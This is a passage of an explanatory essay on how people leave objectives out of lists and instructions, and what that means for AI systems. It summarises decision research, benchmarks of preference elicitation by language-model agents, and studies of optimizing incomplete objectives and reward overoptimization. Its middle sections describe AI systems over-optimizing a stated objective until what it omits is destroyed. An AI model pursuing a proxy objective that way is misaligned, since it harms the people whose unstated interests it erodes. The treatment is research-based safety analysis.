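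Like the house buyer who never thinks of a garden, a student who forgets to list "enjoyment" as an objective may never apply to the company that would have made the third and best offer.

The same simple model gives a rough estimate of this effect. The table shows how good the chosen option is on average, in standard deviations above a typical option, if listed and forgotten objectives are unrelated.

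| | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the objectives listed | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| All objectives listed | 1.03 | 1.42 |

Doubling the number of options helps about as much as completing the list of objectives, and doing both gives nearly twice the gain of either alone. This assumes that the extra options vary as much as the first four, but Siebert and Keeney's first result concerns only their average quality. Completing the list also would not necessarily double the number of options.

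Prompts also don't always lead to more ideas. In Selart and Johansen's study, employees had fewer ideas when they saw the politicians' goals. One plausible reason is that people search for ideas more productively with their own objectives than with someone else's.

### The case for a short list

Some decision analysts argue that lists should be short. Lawrence Phillips proposed that a decision model should be "requisite", with just enough in it to settle the question, and that people can stop adding to it when further work gives them no new insight. Marttunen and colleagues favour concise hierarchies of objectives. One reason for keeping lists short is the effort of scoring every option on every attribute. The US Air Force study compared 43 systems on 134 attributes, which required 5,762 scores.

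Short lists also make choosing easier. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2006), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, looked at how the number of attributes affects how many options remain in the running. An option drops out if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so more options drop out when there are fewer attributes. Fasolo and colleagues suggest that this reduces conflict and makes people more confident, and so less likely to put off a purchase.

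Leaving out objectives can make a choice easier by hiding conflicts between them. The student who lists only two objectives sees that offer A beats offer B on both and rejects B at once, although B is the better offer. This ease is a benefit only if the attributes that would have caused a conflict don't matter to the person.

Phillips's advice works better for deciding what to cut than for deciding when a list is complete. A person who has listed an objective can check whether it could change the result, and drop it if it can't. But running out of new insights doesn't reliably show that nothing is missing, because the business students also stopped too early. A sensible compromise is to make a long list first and then shorten it, using the formula above to see how much weight one can safely cut.

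### Optimizing an incomplete objective

The student's options came from employers, who were not trying to find the job with the highest pay regardless of everything else. The situation changes if someone searches all possible options for the one that does best on the listed objectives.

For example, suppose a scheduling program divides a student's week between work and everything else, with shares x and y, so that x + y = 1. The student values both, with diminishing returns, and the true value of a week is ln x + ln y. But the student mentions only work, so the program keeps increasing x.

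| x (listed) | y (forgotten) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 |

Every step of the program improves the stated objective. At first the program also helps the student, who was working too little. After x = 0.5, though, each further step does harm, and after x = 0.8 the student is worse off than at the start. As x approaches 1, the value falls without limit.

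Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, a human wants more of each of L features of the world, but resources are limited, so the features can't all increase forever. The human gives a robot an objective that covers only J of the L features. The robot then keeps changing the world to increase that objective as much as possible.

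The first theorem shows that if the robot's changes reach a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to improve a listed one, so it would not yet be in a final state. The lowest possible level may still be tolerable.

The second theorem states when the outcome must be bad. Take any level of value u, however low. Given two conditions, the human ends up at or below u, or at least keeps returning there:

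1. The states that are both feasible and worth at least u form a compact set, for every u. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one forgotten feature can fall far enough.

The result doesn't depend on which J features the human lists or on how the robot optimizes. Conversely, if the set in the first condition isn't compact for some u, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the end without this guaranteed loss.

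Two changes to the small case show how each condition can fail. Suppose the student's value were x + y, so that an hour of work could always replace an hour of anything else. The total would stay at 1 however far the program went, and forgetting y would do no harm. The first condition fails because y can fall forever while x makes up for it. Now keep the original value, but suppose y can't fall below 0.3, perhaps because the office closes at night. The program stops at x = 0.7, where the value is −1.56. This is worse than the best week but better than the week the student started with, so the second condition fails.

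Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler requirements that guarantee the first condition. The main one is that each feature's sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of the feature divided by the resources it uses up, never rises and eventually shrinks to zero as the amount of the feature grows. The others are technical. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the theorem deserves attention outside AI too.

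### How far to trust the theorem

The theorem describes the end of the process and says nothing about how soon the harm arrives. Suppose the student cares about work much more, so that the value is 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln y. The best week is now x = 0.95. Going further is harmful, but the student ends up worse off than at x = 0.2 only when y falls below about a ten-trillionth, which is less than a millionth of a second per week. In theory the loss is still unlimited. (Real people also need sleep, so a logarithm is a poor guide at that point, and serious harm would come much earlier.)

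The three reasons an omission may be harmless therefore apply differently under optimization. A small weight delays the damage, and in a case like this one may delay it indefinitely for practical purposes. Even if all the current options are equal on a forgotten objective, omitting it isn't safe, because the robot creates new options that differ on it. A listed objective may rise with a forgotten one at first, but once resources run short, more of one means less of the other.

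Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, so the total rises briefly and then falls.

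The formulas imply that the system ends at about 7.1 on each listed feature and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1. A system that starts above 14.1 ends up worse off, but the loss is limited. The system has no reason to push well-being below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive and so doing it would use up attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the theorem's conditions, but it does so only while every feature stays at zero or above, and that floor prevents unlimited loss. The example therefore illustrates decline well, but not unlimited loss.

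Later work has loosened the theorem's assumption that the robot's objective is exactly right about the features it includes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized a language model's answers against a learned, imperfect copy of a scoring model that stood in for human judgement. As optimization continued, the score from the original model first rose and then fell, so the pattern can occur even when no one has left out an objective.

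The theorem assumes one human with one fixed set of values and a known limit on resources. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out that real optimization problems often affect several people with different goals, and that designers may draw the boundaries of the decision badly or measure the wrong thing. They also describe constraints that guarantee a minimum ethical or social standard. Like the office that closes at night, such a constraint guarantees a minimum of something the objective omits, but designers can only add one for things they have thought of.

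### Stopping, freezing and checking

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to avoid the loss. One is to forbid the robot to change anything that its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain on the listed features is a real gain. The rule is hard to apply, because the robot would have to leave alone many features that nobody has named. It can also prevent all progress. In the small case, freezing y at 0.8 means x can never rise above 0.2.

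The other is to let the human change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because if the robot may destroy any amount of a forgotten feature for a tiny gain on a listed one, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Small steps are guaranteed to help if the robot wastes nothing and reduces a forgotten feature only to improve a listed one, and if the human always lists the features with the highest sensitivity.

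In the scheduling case, work starts with a sensitivity of 5 (1/0.2), and everything else starts with 1.25 (1/0.8). The student should therefore list work, let the program run for a while, and check again. At x = 0.5 both sensitivities are 2, and the student should stop the program. This works only if the program moves slowly enough for the student to check in time. A program that went from 0.2 to 0.99 between two checks would do most of the damage before the student looked. In theory, combining regular checks with frozen features leads to the best state, but it requires the assumptions of both methods.

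Energy modellers use a more modest precaution that doesn't require anyone to watch the process. According to Bergup and colleagues, they often look for many different systems that cost slightly more than the cheapest one, partly because some of these may do well on objectives that the model leaves out. In the small case, the student could ask for every week within 10% of the maximum x and choose among them. The best of these has x = 0.9 and a value of −2.41, which is much better than −4.62 but still worse than the starting point. To beat the starting point, the student would have to give up more than 20% of the maximum work. Looking at near-best options therefore helps most when the loss on the forgotten objective rises steeply close to the maximum.

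Checking and choosing both rely on a person noticing what is wrong. In the model, the human sees the whole state of the world, knows exactly how much each feature matters, and leaves features out only because it is impractical to specify them all. Someone who has forgotten an objective is in a worse position, but may still recognize it when they see a week with no time for friends, just as the business students recognized objectives on the master list. A person is less likely to notice a loss that builds up slowly or falls on somebody else.

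## Asking people what an AI system should aim at

The student in the scheduling example mentioned only work, so the program optimized only work. People tell AI systems their aims in much the same way, often in a single sentence. If people leave out about half of the objectives they would endorse when they write a list unaided, they probably leave out many in a single sentence too, and the system may pursue only part of what they want. This worry is reasonable, but the experiments on lists don't establish it by themselves.

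### From a list to an instruction

The business students were describing their own choices, not instructing a machine. People who choose for themselves can still notice an unpleasant office on a visit, but they may lose that chance if they delegate the choice.

Instructions to an AI system could well be less complete than lists of objectives. A request for "a good internship near Chicago" takes ten seconds to write, far less time than the 2008 students had for their lists. A developer who writes instructions for a travel assistant also has to think of what thousands of strangers want, and even the Seagate executives each named only about a third of their own company's objectives.

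People also leave some objectives out on purpose. Hardly anyone who asks for a restaurant recommendation adds that the food should be safe to eat, because any competent helper would already know that.

The biggest gap in the inference concerns how the system treats omitted objectives. In the additive model and the theorem on incomplete objectives, an omitted objective has no weight. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may supply common objectives that the user never mentioned. The harm from an omission then depends on which objectives it supplies.

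### What prompts leave out

A user can state an objective without naming an attribute to judge it by. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) tested two web research agents, which are language models that search the web and write a report. Each agent compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times. A third of the prompts also asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, a third to long-term resilience, and a third stated no priority.

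No agent asked what the user meant, but nobody was there to answer, so this is little evidence of how the agents would behave in a conversation. Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it, so a user would probably assume that the agent had understood. But in the growth reports that named a stronger company, the agent built on an OpenAI model weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the one built on an Anthropic model looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. Users who cared about growth would have got opposite answers because each agent chose for them how to judge it.

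An unstated attribute doesn't always matter. All nine resilience reports that ranked the companies chose Microsoft, although their reasons partly differed. The study used one pair of companies and six runs per prompt, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill in missing requirements. They used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the researchers checked how often three models met the stated and the unstated ones.

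When a requirement was left out, models met it 22.6 percentage points less often on average. But in 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

| Kind of unstated requirement | Cases in which a model met it at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| All | 41% |
| Format, such as opening with a summary | 71% |
| Found in existing prompts | 65% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 23% |

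The models were good at listing what most users want but much worse at listing what matters only in some situations. A model might predict that Priya wants a well-paid internship, but it can't predict that her father is ill.

The third row suggests that many of the requirements developers write down are things a model would do anyway, and that the ones they forget are harder to guess. But part of this difference comes from how the researchers built their lists. They found some of the unwritten requirements by looking at models' mistakes, so naturally models often missed those.

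Relying on a model to guess unstated requirements is also risky because its guesses change. When developers updated a model, its performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

People can state every requirement, but models meet a smaller share of them when a prompt contains many. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Stating a requirement still seems better than omitting it, since this drop of 14 to 19 points is smaller than the average drop from leaving a requirement out.

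Yang and colleagues also had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state, which raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. This is the same compromise as making a long list and then cutting it, and it has the same limitation. Somebody had to think of all the requirements first, because the program scored each prompt against the full list.

The researchers chose which requirements to leave out of these prompts, and no users took part. The study therefore measures what happens when a prompt omits a requirement, but not which objectives people forget when they write to a model.

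### What assistants find out by asking

An assistant could make up for a short instruction by asking questions. Researchers usually test this with simulated users, language models that play customers with fixed preferences. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, the preferences come in four kinds. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind on a scale from 0 to 1.

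| Kind of preference | When the simulated user reveals it | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The agent asks about it | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | The agent reports trouble meeting it, and the user says it can give way | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The agent explains that it isn't available, and the user accepts a second choice | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | The agent mentions the particular feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

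(The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them.)

Triggered preferences are close to what this report calls recognized objectives. In one example, a runner first hears of carbon-fibre plates when the agent mentions a shoe that has them, and then wants them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied fewer than a quarter of such preferences when shopping. It sent the user an average of only 2.2 messages per shopping task, though the user had almost five preferences.

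Real users may be worse off than the overall scores suggest. Only 7% of the shopping preferences and 16% of the travel ones were triggered, a much smaller share than the business students recognized on the master list. At the rates in the table, a shopper with equal numbers of hidden and triggered preferences would have only about half of them satisfied.

The simulated users are also stricter than people. They deflect any general question about a triggered preference, whereas the 2010 warning got students to add objectives without any specific prompt. Some of the triggered preferences are odd. One shopper wants protein powder in a tub of exactly 19 servings, but only if the agent mentions that size.

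The researchers also tried something like the warning on the agents, which had to declare before each step whether any uncertainty remained that they should raise with the user. This didn't consistently improve their performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score went from 0.711 to 0.715 in shopping and from 0.810 to 0.816 in travel. An older model, Llama 3.1, asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%.

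*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, had similar results. It simulated travellers who reveal preferences only indirectly, for example by mentioning a packed schedule when they want direct flights. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered 26% of the preferences by asking, and the simulated users volunteered another 8% after the conversation stalled. Only about a quarter of the model's messages touched on a preference the user actually had.

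In the same study, when models could recommend several options per booking instead of one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, even though it uncovered fewer preferences (15% instead of 27%). This suggests that offering several options can partly replace asking about preferences. But the benchmark automatically credited the best option offered, so this conclusion depends on the user recognizing that option.

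All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer, stronger models may ask better questions, but better questions alone would not reveal a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

### Criteria that appear with the output

People who use language models at work often discover what they want from a model by reading its answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write tests for a model's answers. The model had to pick out names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets. The practitioners had to choose criteria for a good answer and grade some answers as good or bad.

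Five of the nine users wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One user said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, because grading requires criteria that people have to find by grading.

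The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many criteria people would have found by thinking longer. Some of the drift also looks more like giving in than discovery. Two users first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the answers, they wanted to require it only of most. They may have realized that they had been too strict, or lowered their standards to what the model could do.

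Seeing outputs can also narrow people's attention. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that subject experts and lay users set before and after they saw a model's answers. As they added new criteria, some of their earlier themes became less common, possibly because the answers made certain criteria seem more relevant. Keeney similarly argues that people narrow their attention when they start from the available alternatives.

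### A language model as interviewer

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people, and the results are the best evidence so far that questions can recover what a written instruction leaves out. The interview works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the subject, such as which online articles a person likes to read.
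2. It asks a question, and the person answers in their own words.
3. It reads the conversation so far and asks another question, for five minutes in total.
4. It then reads the transcript and predicts how the person will judge new cases, such as whether they would want to read a particular article.
5. The person judges the same cases, and the researchers compare.

GPT-4 gives its predictions as probabilities. If it puts the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. The researchers compared these scores with GPT-4's scores before it had any information about the person.

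The study covered three subjects: preferences in articles, the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered yes-or-no questions, others answered open questions, and others judged examples that GPT-4 had made up. Another group wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled real news stories. The study had 388 participants, about 28 per group.

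Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraph in all three subjects, though for the ethics of stealing bread the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all interview types, interviews beat the paragraph in only six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewards speed. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

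The email task is the clearest example of what people leave out of written instructions. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". For this task, the written paragraphs were slightly worse than no information, perhaps by chance. In a published interview about email addresses, GPT-4 asked about subdomains, special characters and length. The participant allowed underscores but not plus signs, and set a limit of 128 characters. Someone describing a valid address from memory could easily forget to mention a length limit.

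The researchers measured prediction, which can improve because an interview turns up a new objective or because it adds detail to one already in the paragraph. They didn't count how many new objectives the interviews turned up. The paragraph writers also got no warning and no second attempt, so a fairer comparison would give them both.

An interviewer might also create the preferences it reports, as Slovic's work suggests. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often the interviewed participants and the paragraph writers said yes to each test question, and found no difference. With groups this small, they could have missed a modest shift.

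### Rewards that specialists write

Like casual users, professionals make mistakes when they write objectives for machines. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and engineers write the reward function that defines what earns reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for flaws in such functions, applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of them.

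Engineers can also think of an objective but give it too little weight. Suppose a function gives a car 1 point per kilometre and takes away 10 for a crash. A car that crashes every 20 kilometres earns a net 10 points over that distance, while a parked car earns none, so the function rewards driving that nobody would want. The result therefore doesn't measure what share of their objectives engineers miss, but it does show that specialists can publish objectives that conflict with their own judgement.

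Priya's test for completeness also works for finding omissions in a reward function. The engineers can imagine two trips that earn the same reward, one smooth and one full of hard braking. If they prefer the smooth trip, they have left out comfort.

Some omissions happen earlier, when engineers decide what to measure. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a transit model represents a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. The model can't optimize for passengers' comfort if it contains nothing about the inside of the bus.

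The problem apparently remained unsolved three years after Knox and colleagues' paper. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that developers of self-driving cars still give too little attention to designing the reward. It adds that the objectives conflict and that the right behaviour depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

### Learning from choices instead

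A common reply is that the system shouldn't ask for a list at all, but should watch what people choose and infer what they care about. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. A simple version assumes that a person who can choose between A and B picks A with probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two options' scores on objective *i*. The system adjusts the weights wᵢ until they fit the person's actual choices.

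Choices can't reveal how much someone values an objective if the options never differ on it. If every internship Priya compares leaves her weekends free, then aᵢ − bᵢ in the formula is zero for that objective, and any weight fits her choices equally well. So the system learns nothing about how much she values free weekends, and may later pick a job that requires weekend work.

Choices may also have the same gaps as lists, because a system that learns from them can't learn about an objective that the person forgot while choosing. If it saw the student in the previous section take offer A, it would conclude that learning, enjoyment and location matter little to the student, as the student's short list implied.

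Recent benchmarks for personal assistants rely on past behaviour. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), an agent that operates a phone sees a log of what the user did, when and where, and has to infer the user's preferences or ask a simulated user about them. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) also has agents infer preferences from a user's history, and some of its tasks depend on circumstances missing from the current request. These are sensible tests of memory and inference, but a log can't show a preference that the user has never had occasion to act on.

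Li and colleagues offer some evidence that questions can reveal more than judgements. For articles, open questions led to significantly better predictions than labels on real news stories did. But participants had only five minutes, which limited how many stories they could label. An assistant that watched someone for a year would have far more to learn from.

A clear advantage of judgements over lists is that they can correct a badly stated rule, as with the ".edu" address. This works best when the cases differ on the relevant objective and the person has time to notice. A system could make such corrections more likely by showing options that differ on features nobody has mentioned.

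### Keeping the objective uncertain

Another reply is to build systems that treat the stated objective as incomplete and ask when in doubt. Suppose a travel agent program scores hotel A 0.1 higher than hotel B on the user's stated objectives. It estimates a 10% chance that the user is a light sleeper, in which case B would be better overall by 0.6 because it is quiet. Without asking, it should book A, because 0.9 × 0.1 is more than 0.1 × 0.6. Asking lets it switch to B if the user is a light sleeper, which is worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on average, so it should ask unless the question would annoy the user by more than 0.06.

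If the program's list of possible objectives leaves out noise, however, the program gives zero probability to the user caring about it. It then calculates no benefit from asking about noise, so it never asks. Being unsure how much the user cares about price and location doesn't help. The program has to allow for objectives that aren't on its list.

Current systems seem to have trouble noticing when they need to ask. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a test in which follow-up questions helped agents fix software from incomplete instructions, but the agents had difficulty detecting that something was missing. The uncertainty prompt in *AcCoRD* didn't solve this problem.

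The decision research suggests a partial answer. People's first lists of objectives usually have gaps, so an assistant can assume that an instruction is incomplete without detecting a particular gap. It can then ask the user to think again, ideally with the 2010 warning rather than a plain request for a review. It can also mention specific features that distinguish the options, such as the quiet street, to bring up objectives that the user would still miss.

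### Revising after use

The third reply is to let people change the objective after they have seen what it produces. The EvalGen users did this spontaneously, and revision can catch omissions that thinking longer beforehand would not.

A revised objective isn't necessarily a better one, though. In *EvalAssist* (2025), which describes another tool for judging a model's answers, some users wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely, and others left them so vague that the model had to interpret them. One EvalGen user twice gave an answer a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

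People's criteria can also change without their clearly having discovered a new objective. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) asked scientists at one institution to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, and each person rated one of the ideas in both. Their preferences changed. The researchers couldn't rule out that familiarity with the repeated idea had affected the ratings, and two rounds can't show whether the criteria would eventually settle. If they don't, a system that always follows the latest version may be responding to random variation. Keeping the earlier versions and asking the person why something changed would help to distinguish a recovered objective from a passing mood.

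Revision also comes too late for some mistakes. A user can reject a bad draft more easily than undo a non-refundable booking. So it makes sense to work out the objective more carefully beforehand when the system will act quickly or irreversibly, and to rely on revision when it only makes suggestions.

### Which aids have reached AI systems

Researchers have tried only some of the aids from the decision research on people who instruct AI systems, and mostly without comparison groups.

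| Aid | Tried with AI systems? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the list is incomplete | Not on users. *AcCoRD* prompted the agent instead | No consistent gain |
| Target number of objectives | Apparently not | |
| Categories | Apparently not | |
| Interview questions | Yes, by Li and colleagues | Better than a written paragraph in six of ten comparisons |
| Asking "Why is that important?" | Only in passing, within some of GPT-4's open questions | Not measured separately |
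| Prepared or drafted list | Yes, by Shankar and colleagues | Eight of nine users said it reflected what they wanted |
| Looking at outputs or options | Yes, by Shankar and colleagues | Five of nine wanted to add criteria |
| Other people's reviews | Yes, in *CritLens* | Eight users rated its help in finding criteria 4.1 out of 5 |

Some of the favourable opinions about drafted lists may be agreement without much thought, like some of the checks people make on a master list. EvalGen let people choose how to begin, and six of the nine immediately asked the model for criteria, which is the opposite of the order decision researchers recommend. Only one wrote a criterion first, and two started by grading.

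The warning is the easiest of the untested aids to provide, and a trial would be simple. Students looking for an internship would write an instruction for an AI system that will shortlist openings for them. Half of them, chosen at random, would then read the 2010 warning and could add to what they had written. For these students, the system would draw up one shortlist from the original instruction and another from the revised one. For the rest, it would draw up both from the original. Each student would rate both shortlists without knowing which was which. After rating them, the students would see a master list, which researchers would use to calculate the missed share. The ratings would show whether the added objectives led to better options, which the 2010 experiments did not test.
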